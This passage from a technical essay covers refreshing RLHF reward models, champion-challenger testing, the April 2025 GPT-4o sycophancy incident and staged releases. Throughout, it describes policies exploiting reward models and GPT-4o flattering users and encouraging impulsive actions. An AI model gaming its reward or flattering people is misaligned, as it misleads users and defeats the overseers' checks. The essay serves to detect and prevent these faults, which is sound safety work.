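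Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. The trained models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model compared their answers with the source of each answer hidden.

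| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical correction against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences against practical correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The evidence for the practical correction is weak. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and the correction's win rate is only 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training runs.

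The better result has a different weakness, which is that its "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model that scored answers higher when it assigned them higher probability. Correcting towards these preferences pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty does, which may explain part of the advantage. The comparisons also leave out the original model, so they can't show whether ordinary training made the policy worse than it was at the start.

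Planning ahead could be dangerous outside this experiment. Gauthier and colleagues' formula gives a policy no reason to hide an exploit until a later refresh, since it counts only the score after the reward model has responded. But the exact steering term also favours answers that would raise future scores undeservedly. They describe flattery as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way. If raters enjoy flattery, their labels will not correct it. The simpler correction has the same limit, because in practice U would be what raters prefer.

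### Do the two experiments conflict?

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, while Gauthier and colleagues argue that repeated RLHF can collapse. Their language-model experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Wolf and colleagues' safest method | Gauthier and colleagues' ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each reward model update | All comparisons so far | The newest comparisons |
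| Reward model | Starts again from the same base model each round | Only the last layer learns |
| Policy | Restarts from the supervised checkpoint | Continues throughout |
| Length | Four long rounds | 500 short steps |

Gauthier and colleagues tested some of these differences in a small simulation. Each of the policy's answers was a list of ten numbers, and one particular list had the highest true value. A reward model with two layers of 32 units learned from the latest 50 answers. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best list and then drifted away.

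Widening each layer to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training the small reward model on every answer since the start also largely eliminated it, and the policy came close to the peak. Keeping the latest 500 answers instead of the latest one did not reliably help. At five new answers per step, 500 answers covered only the last 100 of 4,000 steps, so the reward model could still forget what it had learned earlier.

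These results agree with Wolf and colleagues' on the value of old data. They also fit Hardt's assumptions, because collapse happened when the reward model was too small to fit the target and old cases dropped out of its training set. But a small reward model doesn't always lead to collapse. Wolf and colleagues' smallest was a hundredth the size of the simulated rater and still improved from round to round when the policy restarted.

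The experiments don't settle whether restarts are necessary. In the small simulation, keeping all the data was enough without restarts. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies failed, but their reward models were trained on only a sample of the old comparisons. A lab that can't discard months of training would need to know whether continuing a policy is safe if the reward model is trained on all the old data.

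### Reweighting old preferences

Ackermann and colleagues provide some evidence that a policy can continue safely. After each stage of training, they retrain the reward model on reweighted old comparisons and then train the same policy further. Win rates against reference answers rose on both tasks they tried:

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
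| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several seeds. The improvement on chat was much smaller than on summaries.

The weight of a comparison between answers a₁ and a₂ is

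w = [π_now(a₁ | q) · π_now(a₂ | q)] / [π_old(a₁ | q) · π_old(a₂ | q)]

These ratios become extreme for long texts. If both answers have 50 tokens and the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, w is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the training set. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the ratio to a small power (0.001 in their main language experiments), which turns 14,000 into about 1.01.

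Because these weights are nearly equal, the reweighting may have little effect. Changing the power from 0.001 to 0.03 kept the win rate between 70% and 74%, with no clear trend. Ordinary training reached 64%. Most of the gain came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy. The remaining four points of the gain come from single runs, and the win rate varied by two or three points between seeds in the repeated experiment. The full method works well on summaries, but there is only modest evidence that the weights themselves help.

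More frequent retraining made the results worse. The policy did best when it trained on 100,000 samples before each new reward model, and did worse with 50,000 or 25,000. Whenever the reward model changed, the researchers reset the value function, a part of the training algorithm that predicts the average score for each prompt. It needed time to become accurate again, which they suspect is why frequent retraining hurt the policy.

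Reweighting also requires the probability the old policy assigned to each old answer. A lab can record this for its own models but not for comparisons bought from elsewhere. Reweighting cannot help if the old data contain no examples of what the policy now does.

### Updating both models without new labels

In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model on new answers without new human labels. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy and a reward model of the same size. The reward model ranked the policy's answers, and they trained the policy on these rankings. They then paired answers from the updated policy with answers from the previous one, labelled the newer answer in each pair as better, and trained the reward model on these pairs and some of the earlier rankings. Finally, they trained the policy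 again with the refreshed reward model.

The policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares chat answers. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which has harder technical questions, rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. A policy trained for three rounds with a fixed reward model reached 47.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.7% on Arena-Hard, even though it had more prompts for policy training.

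The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, increased from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of this gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. Small changes on ordinary and difficult chat cancelled each other out, and accuracy on safety was unchanged. Shi and colleagues explain that the policy was already strong at reasoning, so its updates there produced better training pairs.

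The method works only if the newer answer is better. If the policy has learned to flatter users, its newer answers will contain more flattery, and retraining on labels that favor them will reinforce the reward model's preference for flattery instead of correcting it.

Shi and colleagues keep the version of the policy that beats its predecessor most often, and they remove pairs in which the older answer scores much higher than the newer one. Both safeguards rely on the existing reward model's scores, so an exploit, which by definition scores well, would pass them. Meta's chat team tries to keep the win rate under its reward model below 65%, whereas this method selects the version with the highest win rate and stops only if none reaches 60%. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimisation may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

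A lab can reduce this risk by including some human labels in every round. Hardt calculates how genuine data stabilise a language model that also trains on its own text, and the same reasoning suggests how to treat machine-made labels. If 20% of each round's data are genuine and the rest come from the latest model, each round removes a fifth of the remaining error, leaving about 11% of the original error after ten rounds. If the lab instead adds each round's mixture to a pool and never discards anything, about 66% is left, assuming the pool started at the size of one round's data. Old machine-made data preserve the mistakes of the models that produced them, so even a lab that keeps its old human labels should replace its old machine-made ones at each refresh.

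### What to put in a refresh set

Fresh comparisons should use answers from the policy that the new reward model will train, because those are the answers it will have to score first. They also need some variety, since if every answer comes from the latest policy at its usual settings, the comparisons will still lack clarifying questions. The lab can add answers from older policies, from other models, or from prompts that explicitly request a different approach, and have raters compare them with the policy's usual answers. Some of the added answers should be ones that the reward model scores poorly, since it may be underrating good answers among them.

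Including old comparisons in the training data keeps the reward model from forgetting, and Shi and colleagues found this even with machine-made labels. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons between successive policies, its accuracy fell slightly. When they used only the earlier rankings, which left out the policy's current answers, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 points lower on Arena-Hard than it did with a mixture of both.

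Old data also matter if the policy restarts from the supervised checkpoint each round. Its early answers resemble that checkpoint's, and only later do they resemble those of the policy that produced the newest comparisons. If the reward model were trained only on the newest batch, the answers it scored early in the round would be the least similar to its training data.

The lab should keep known exploits in the training set. Once a repair succeeds, fresh data no longer contains them, and a later reward model may overrate them again. None of the experiments on repeated RLHF tests this directly. The closest evidence is *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, which found that adding high-scoring bad answers to the training data made RLHF more stable.

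A refresh set needs good answers that resemble the exploits. If every question in the set were an evasion, like those Cursor's coding agent asked, the reward model could learn to penalise all questions. For each exploit, the lab can include a similar answer in which the same feature is appropriate, and ask raters to judge both against answers without that feature.

These studies don't establish the best proportions of old and fresh comparisons. If the lab adds each batch to the pool without reweighting, the fresh share shrinks, and after ten equal batches the newest is 10% of the data. The lab could keep the older comparisons but give fresh ones more weight, and choose that weight by testing reward models trained with different weights on audited pairs from the current policy.

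### When old labels become wrong

Keeping all the old preference data is clearly right only if raters would still make the same choices. The experiments on repeated RLHF used simulated raters whose preferences never changed, so the results could not show any harm from outdated preferences.

Retraining on old comparisons along with new ones could do a lot of harm if tastes change. Suppose a lab has ten equal batches in which raters chose the answer with emojis 70% of the time over the same answer without them. Then tastes change, and raters choose it only 30% of the time. After two new batches, a reward model that learned from all twelve would still predict that raters choose emojis 63% of the time. This prediction would fall to 50% only after ten new batches. A 63% preference corresponds to a reward about 0.55 points higher for the answer with emojis. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a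 policy that fully maximised the penalised reward would multiply the odds of using emojis by about 240, although most raters now prefer answers without them.

The lab could give older batches less weight. If each batch has half the weight of the next newer one, the predicted preference falls to 40% after two new batches. But the twelve batches then carry only about as much information as three equally weighted ones, so the lab loses most of the benefit of a larger training set. The weighting also discounts old labels that are still correct, such as those on whether a program runs.

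A more selective approach is to test the old labels before using them. The lab can send current raters a sample of 200 old pairs from each topic or style. In the emoji example, old and new labels would agree 58% of the time if tastes had not changed and 42% if they had. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the lab could easily detect the difference. If tastes had changed, it would relabel or remove the old emoji comparisons and keep the rest.

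A change of guidelines is easier to handle because the lab knows when it happened and can check the labels collected before then. When raters gradually tire of a phrase, the lab has no such date and has to repeat the test regularly. Relabelled pairs contain only what old policies wrote. They can be used to teach the reward model that raters no longer like emojis, but the lab needs fresh comparisons to see what the policy has started writing instead.

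## Champion-challenger tests of a new reward model

A lab that has retrained its reward model on old and fresh comparisons still has to decide whether to use the new version. Banks make this kind of decision by testing a challenger (the candidate) against the champion (the version in use). *Scoring and Modeling*, a March 2007 chapter in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, describes how this works for credit cards. Software manages existing accounts with a strategy, a set of rules for matters such as raising credit limits or chasing late payments. The bank tries a challenger strategy on some accounts and keeps the champion on the rest.

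In this example, the bank tests its strategy as well as the score, because it can still lose money if it acts badly on a more accurate score. A lab likewise has to test both the reward model, which is like the score, and the training run that turns the reward model's scores into a policy, which is like the strategy.

### What US regulators expect of banks

For fifteen years, the main US text on testing bank models was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same text as a bulletin (OCC, 2011). Under this guidance, banks were to carry out "parallel outcomes analysis" when they adjusted a model, which means checking the forecasts of both the old and new versions against what happened. If the new version did no better, it probably needed further changes before the bank used it.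 Validators were to have no stake in the result and enough authority to challenge the model's developers. Banks were also to review every model at least once a year.

The same guidance explains why a model's users are poor judges of it. They seldom question results that benefit them, and they may assume that a model is sound because business is going well.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced this text with joint guidance, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An OCC bulletin from the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. It still recommends comparing a model's outputs with real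 outcomes and monitoring the model in use. But it drops the annual review, and its section on outcomes no longer mentions testing old and new versions in parallel. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. A bank that trained its own chatbot would have trouble applying this distinction, because a reward model only returns a number, while the policy trained with it is generative.

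In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess AI systems, mainly the generative and agentic ones left out in April. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework sets no requirements for banks but suggests that they monitor rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and adapt their validation to how quickly a system changes.

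None of these documents applies to an AI lab, but for a lab that wants a template, the withdrawn 2011 text is the most useful on comparing two versions of a model.

### Replay, shadow running and live split tests

A bank can compare two models in three main ways.

**Replay** runs the challenger on stored cases with known outcomes. It is quick and affects no customers. But a bank has no outcomes for the applicants its champion rejected, because it never lent to them. The FDIC manual describes how developers estimate which of them would have repaid, since lending to them to find out would cost too much. If the challenger would have accepted many of these applicants, its replay results depend partly on those estimates.

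In **shadow running**, the challenger runs on new cases as they arrive, while the champion still makes every decision. The bank can see whether the challenger works on live data and where the two models disagree, but not what would have happened if the bank had followed the challenger.

**A live split test** randomly assigns each case to the champion or the challenger and uses that model's decision. It shows how customers respond to the challenger's decisions, but some customers suffer if those decisions are bad.

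All three work for a reward model that chooses which candidate answer to show a user, but they work much less well for one that trains a policy.

### Why a reward model fits the scheme badly

A reward model used only in training can't affect the answers users see until the lab has trained a policy on its scores. To compare two reward models on live traffic, the lab has to train a policy on each one and split the traffic evenly between the two policies.

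Raw scores from the champion and challenger aren't comparable. Banks have a milder version of this problem. The best-known US credit scores run from 300 to 850. In 2006 the credit bureaus introduced a rival, VantageScore, with a scale of 501 to 990, and the FDIC manual warned that many people would get a higher number on the new scale without being any safer to lend to. Banks calibrate the two scales by recording what share of borrowers at each score later default. They can then treat two scores with the same default rate as equivalent.

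A lab can calibrate only the gaps between scores, because a reward model's scores have no common zero. Suppose the champion scores one answer a point above another and the challenger scores it two points above. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the champion predicts that 73% of raters will prefer that answer and the challenger predicts 88%. If 73% is right for pairs like this, the challenger's scale is stretched and the lab should halve its scores. More generally, the lab can find the factor c for which

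P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · [r(a) − r(b)]))

best fits the raters' choices, and multiply the challenger's scores by it.

Without this correction, the same KL penalty would restrain the challenger's policy less. With a penalty of strength 0.1, a one-point lead in reward can multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000, and a two-point lead by nearly 500 million. The challenger's policy would move further from its starting point just because its rewards are on a larger scale, and the lab might mistake this for a difference in how the two reward models rank answers.

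Stored answers cause the most serious problem. They come from a policy trained on the champion's scores, so they include many answers that the champion overrates but almost none that only the challenger overrates. If the policy now gives a certain bad answer once in 100,000 times, a replay of 1,000 stored answers has a 1% chance of including it, yet training on a challenger that overrates it could make it common.

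Replaying stored answers therefore favours the challenger. Suppose two equally good reward models each overrate a different bad habit. The policy has already learned the habit the champion overrates, so that habit is common in the stored answers, while the one the challenger overrates hardly appears. The challenger will win the replay easily, but a policy trained on it may become just as bad.

A sensible test of a new reward model first measures its accuracy and the current model's on audited pairs, then briefly trains a policy against each and has people judge the results, and finally compares the policies on live users. Each step takes more resources than the last, so a lab can drop the weakest challengers early.

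### Accuracy on audited pairs

The lab's standing audit sample supplies the pairs. Because both reward models judge the same pairs, the lab should use a test designed for matched data. Suppose there are 480 pairs:

| | Champion right | Champion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger right** | 270 | 90 |
| **Challenger wrong** | 60 | 60 |

The challenger agrees with the raters on 360 pairs, or 75%, and the champion on 330, or 69%. The 330 pairs on which both are right or both are wrong can't show which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 150 pairs on which one is right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The statistic is

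(90 − 60)² / (90 + 60) = 900 / 150 = 6.0

By chance alone, a value at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). A common correction for small samples lowers the statistic to 5.6 and raises p to 0.018. The estimated gain is 6.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 11.2 points, so the challenger is probably better on these pairs, but perhaps only slightly.

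A test for two separate samples would have given p ≈ 0.03. The matched test has a larger advantage when the models usually agree. If they had disagreed on only 50 pairs, 40 in the challenger's favour and 10 in the champion's, the gain in accuracy would be the same but the test statistic would be 18.

Label errors make the difference between the two reward models look smaller than it is. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a true split of 100 to 50 would appear as 90 to 60.

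Testing many challengers makes it more likely that one will win by luck. Suppose a lab tests ten that are only as good as the champion, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each has a 2.5% chance of a significant win, so if the results are independent, the chance of at least one such win is about 22%. The lab should confirm the winner on new pairs.

The lab should also read the 60 pairs that only the champion gets right. If they are scattered across topics, they may be noise. If 20 of them concern medical advice, the challenger is probably worse than the champion at judging it, even though its overall accuracy is higher.

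Some of the pairs should come from policies trained against neither reward model, such as the supervised checkpoint or another company's model. This reduces the bias towards the challenger but doesn't remove it, because only training against the challenger reliably produces the answers it overrates.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

A reward model's higher accuracy score is useful only if it leads to a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this link with a harder successor to RewardBench. On most questions, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the original.

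The new scores correlated strongly with performance when the reward models chose the best of several answers from a fixed policy, but less well with performance in reinforcement learning. A high-scoring reward model could still train a poor policy, especially if it was built on a different base model from the policy's. The researchers therefore advise labs to apply the top-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own models, rather than simply use that reward model for RLHF.

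*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the speed of training also depends on how much the scores vary across the policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores good answers only 0.01 points above bad ones. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, even full training would multiply the odds of a good answer over a bad one by only about 1.1. A less accurate model with larger gaps could improve the policy more in the same time. The paper also shows that a reward model may separate one policy's answers well but barely separate another's, so the lab can't assume that the better reward model for one policy is better for all of them.

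Rescaling the scores fixes this only if all the gaps between them are too small. If the gaps are too small only where the policy needs to improve, multiplying every score by ten would exaggerate the other gaps.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), the most heavily hardened reward model was less accurate than the original but trained better policies. The audited pairs are better for ruling out clearly worse challengers than for picking the winner.

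### A short training run against each model

Next, the lab trains one policy against the champion and another against the challenger. Both should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts. The lab should compare them at the same KL divergence from that checkpoint, since one may move away from it faster than the other. It should also repeat each run with several random seeds, since overoptimisation starts at different points with different seeds.

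Raters then compare the two policies' answers to each prompt without knowing which policy produced which answer. If the challenger's policy has a true win rate of 60%, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of a significant result. If its true win rate is only 55%, the lab needs about 780. The lab should not use either reward model as the judge, since each policy was trained to score highly on one of them.

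A short run can end before the policy starts exploiting the reward model. In the *InfoRM* experiments, the warning statistic for an ordinary reward model jumped between steps 600 and 700, so a 500-step trial would have missed the jump. The lab can make exploits appear sooner by weakening the KL penalty in both runs. Some of these exploits might never appear in normal training, but the lab would know to watch for them.

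The trial also produces the answers that were missing from the logs. The lab can take pairs of answers from the challenger's policy, have raters label them, and repeat the accuracy test. If the challenger's accuracy falls from 75% on the original pairs to 60% on these, its policy is already producing answers that the challenger misjudges. Raters should start with answers that the challenger scores highly but the old champion scores very low.

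### A live comparison

Raters usually judge one answer or a short conversation, so they can miss faults that appear only after weeks of use or only when people ask about their own lives. A live split test can catch these faults if the lab assigns each user, rather than each message, to a policy, so that everyone uses one version throughout.

The choice of measure matters as much as the design of the test. If users' ratings helped to train the new policy, the same ratings will tend to favour it in the test. Cursor's published live results raise the same concern, since its measures may overlap with its reward. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a serious example of this problem.

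### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Teams tested many small training changes separately, combined the promising ones into one model, and evaluated that model for launch. OpenAI had released five major updates this way since May 2024.

Reinforcement learning for these models combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to make better use of fresher data and of memory, a feature that draws on a user's past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

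The combined model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought users' ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the effect. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

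Changes that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer normally scores 0.8 points less than an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.3 points. Flattery still scores 0.5 points less after any one change, but 0.1 points more after all three. With a KL penalty strength of 0.1, a fully trained policy would cut the odds of the flattering answer by a factor of about 150 after one change, but nearly triple them after all three.

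OpenAI did not skip testing the combined model. It used four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations**, on datasets covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** focused mostly on harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the launch process.
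- **A small A/B test**, a live split test with a small number of users, suggested that people liked the new model.
- **Hands-on testing by experts**, which staff called "vibe checks", raised doubts. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, but some testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off.

The company had to choose between favorable measurements and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

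The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the release in advance. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

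OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison found that statement "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer second statement to a good report on a technical outage. In his post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. He was also surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs ratings as a reward before. The company may have done so, since its first statement describes such ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and its second describes the April thumbs signal as an additional one.

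### What a better test would have needed

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices between answers, and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, they will do so both in training and in the test, so this A/B test was unlikely to penalise the new model for flattery. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. The 2011 bank guidance warns of this difficulty when it says that people rarely challenge a result that favours them.

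A better test would have measured sycophancy directly. For example, a lab can ask the same factual question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and count how often the policy agrees with both. This requires no user ratings, and McNemar's test works here too. Suppose only the new policy agrees with both sides on 60 of 500 questions, and only the old policy does so on 25. The statistic is 35²/85, or 14.4. If the two policies were equally sycophantic, a value at least this large would occur about once in 7,000 tests.

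Such a test works only for a fault that somebody has thought of. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could have built a test for it before the launch. For an unexpected fault, the lab has to depend on people who use the model and notice something odd. Before launch, it should collect the answers that bother them and have independent raters compare these with the old policy's answers. OpenAI could also have delayed the update a few days for a targeted test, though it describes its choice as one between launching and withholding the update.

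Giving every tester a veto would have drawbacks too. People who know a model well may dislike any change in its tone, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had objected to updates that later did well. Banks face a similar question when staff overrule a model's decision, and the 2011 guidance told them to record these overrides and check how they turned out. If a lab did the same with testers' objections, it would learn how much weight to give them.

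The lab should also rerun training with each change left out in turn. Three changes would require four runs, one with everything and three with one change missing, while testing every combination would take eight. If sycophancy falls sharply without the thumbs signal, the lab knows to remove that signal. OpenAI would still have needed a measure of sycophancy to detect the fault, but these runs would have given it evidence to test its tentative explanation.

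### Whether the reforms held

OpenAI promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and consider an early trial with volunteers for some releases. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The first statement added that OpenAI was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

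OpenAI did build a sycophancy test. In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, it reported a score of 0.052 for the main chat model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but if the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores, the test would be less independent. The same would be true of the real-traffic measurements if they used that grader.

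OpenAI's broader promise to catch unexpected behaviour before launch is harder to assess. The later goblin habit, another side effect of a reward signal for personality, suggests that OpenAI did not fully keep it. Mentioning goblins is far less harmful than encouraging someone's worst impulses, so even a tester who noticed the habit might not have blocked a launch. Neither case shows how many faults the new process stopped, because faults caught before launch seldom become public.

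### Split tests when people adapt

Facebook has run live split tests in which some of the people tested were trying to defeat the system. When Facebook suspects an account is fake, it can ask the owner to pass a check, such as solving a visual puzzle or confirming a phone number. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, describes how the company tests changes to these checks.

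The share of accounts that pass a new check can mislead, because any extra accounts it lets through may be real people or mostly fakes. Facebook therefore has to find out what kind of account passed. Expert reviewers can judge this after watching an account's behaviour for a while, but estimating the shares of real and fake accounts to within five percentage points takes about 400 labels per test group. With several experiments a week and repeated measurements of each, the team would have needed tens of thousands of labels a week.

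It trained a model to imitate the reviewers. After an account passed, the model waited for signs such as time spent reading posts or reports from other users, then classified the account as abusive, benign or too empty to judge. The first version soon deteriorated. Its precision for the benign class, the share of its benign labels that were correct, fell from 76% to 25% between March and June 2018 because one of its main signals had stopped separating real accounts from fake ones. The final version retrained every day on recent human labels. Its precision for the three classes was between 71% and 78% in November 2018 and between 61% and 74% six months later.

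Labels this rough can still show which version is better. Suppose an AI judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, whichever policy wrote it. A policy that truly wins 60% of comparisons will appear to win 56%, a smaller lead but still a lead. The lab can therefore use the judge to drop weak challengers and save human raters for the promising ones. Facebook did this in more than 120 experiments over about ten months. It used 20,000 human labels and estimates that it avoided collecting another 50,000.

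The direction can change if the tested feature affects the labels directly. The first version of Facebook's model treated having a mobile number as a sign of a real account. But one of the checks required a mobile number, so an experiment that sent more people to that check would have appeared to let more real people through even if it hadn't. Kozlov and colleagues removed the signal. OpenAI's thumbs ratings were a similarly flawed test of the GPT-4o update, because the update had trained the model to get good ratings.

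After making a new check standard, Facebook also left a small group of accounts on the old one and kept comparing the two groups. In three cases, the share of abusive accounts getting through the new check later shifted because attackers had adapted to it. The team found out quickly enough to respond, but would have counted all three changes as successes if the test had ended at launch.

A policy in training adapts to a new reward model much as those attackers adapted to a new check. The lab can follow Facebook's example by continuing a small training run against the old champion after the switch. If the new policy's advantage in human comparisons shrinks as both runs continue, the new policy has probably begun to exploit the challenger. The lab can also keep a small group of users on the old policy, because the first week's results can mislead even when no users are hostile. People who enjoy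 a warmer, more flattering model at first may be tired of it after a month.

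## Staged release, rollback and failures of fast updates

A new reward model that has passed every test can still do damage after deployment. Software companies expect the same risk from their own changes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of advice for engineers, reports that most incidents at the company begin with a release of new code or settings.

The standard protection is a staged release. Engineers give the new version to a small share of machines or users, compare the results with the rest, and increase the share in steps if all goes well. Before they start, they set limits, called halt conditions, that stop the release automatically if the new version crosses them. They then roll back to an earlier version.

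### How small a first stage can be

Google uses "canary" for the part of the service that receives the change and "control" for the rest. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it receives, but if the canary handles 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An increase that small is hard to see in the overall error rate, so the halt condition should compare the canary with the control.

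A halt condition that is too strict stops good releases, and operators may ignore it or switch it off. Google therefore advises using no more than about a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they reflect problems users would notice. It also advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a fault. A lab has the same problem if it refreshes its reward model and revises its guidelines in the same week.

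The canary also needs enough traffic. Suppose 2% of conversations with the old policy end in a complaint, and the lab wants to halt if the new policy raises this to 2.5%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the lab needs about 5,200 conversations, provided it already knows the old rate precisely. A canary with 1% of a million daily conversations would collect these in about half a day. A sequential test might take twice as long. A fault that affects one conversation in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the 5,200.

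*Canary Release* distinguishes this kind of check, a canary, from a live split test. A canary should finish in minutes or hours and catches large, obvious faults, while a split test looks for smaller differences in quality and can take days to reach statistical significance.

### Three defences that harmed their own customers

Security companies have a strong reason to skip staged release, since any delay leaves customers open to a new attack. Three of them have released updates that caused the kind of harm staging should limit. Cloudflare (2025) and CrowdStrike (*External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024) published detailed post-mortems. Microsoft described the errors in its business email service, Exchange Online, only in short status notices.

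| | Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Exchange Online, 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The list of inputs for a bot-detection model | Rules for recognising attacks | A machine-learning model that detects spam |
| Usual interval between updates | Five minutes | None stated; updates follow new threats | Not disclosed |
| Spread | Most of the network's core traffic | Millions of Windows computers | Mail from Gmail accounts; number of users not disclosed |
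| Recovery | About three hours for most traffic, under six for everything | About 99% of Windows installations back online after ten days | About six days |
| Location of the fault | Delivery | Delivery | Model |

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and scores each request for signs that it came from a bot. The scoring model reads a file listing its features, and a database query rebuilds that file every few minutes. Cloudflare considers it critical to release the file often and fast because attackers change tactics quickly.

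At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed database permissions. The change gave the query access to a second copy of the feature list, so it wrote duplicates into the file. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for 200 features and crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare normally uses about 60 features, so doubling the list would have produced only about 120. The company says the list more than doubled but does not explain how it passed 200.

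The database change was itself a staged release, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Only the updated parts of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down too. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline (elsewhere the post-mortem puts the start at 11:20). Finding the cause took more than two of the three hours, and engineers began restoring an old file at 13:37. They confirmed at 14:24 that it worked and had it across the network by 14:30.

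Cloudflare had no simple check to reject an oversized file before it reached every machine, and its software could not fall back to the previous file. The company promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks users' input, add more switches for turning a feature off across the network, and review how each part of the software fails. It did not promise to release the file in stages. The network had another outage on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company.

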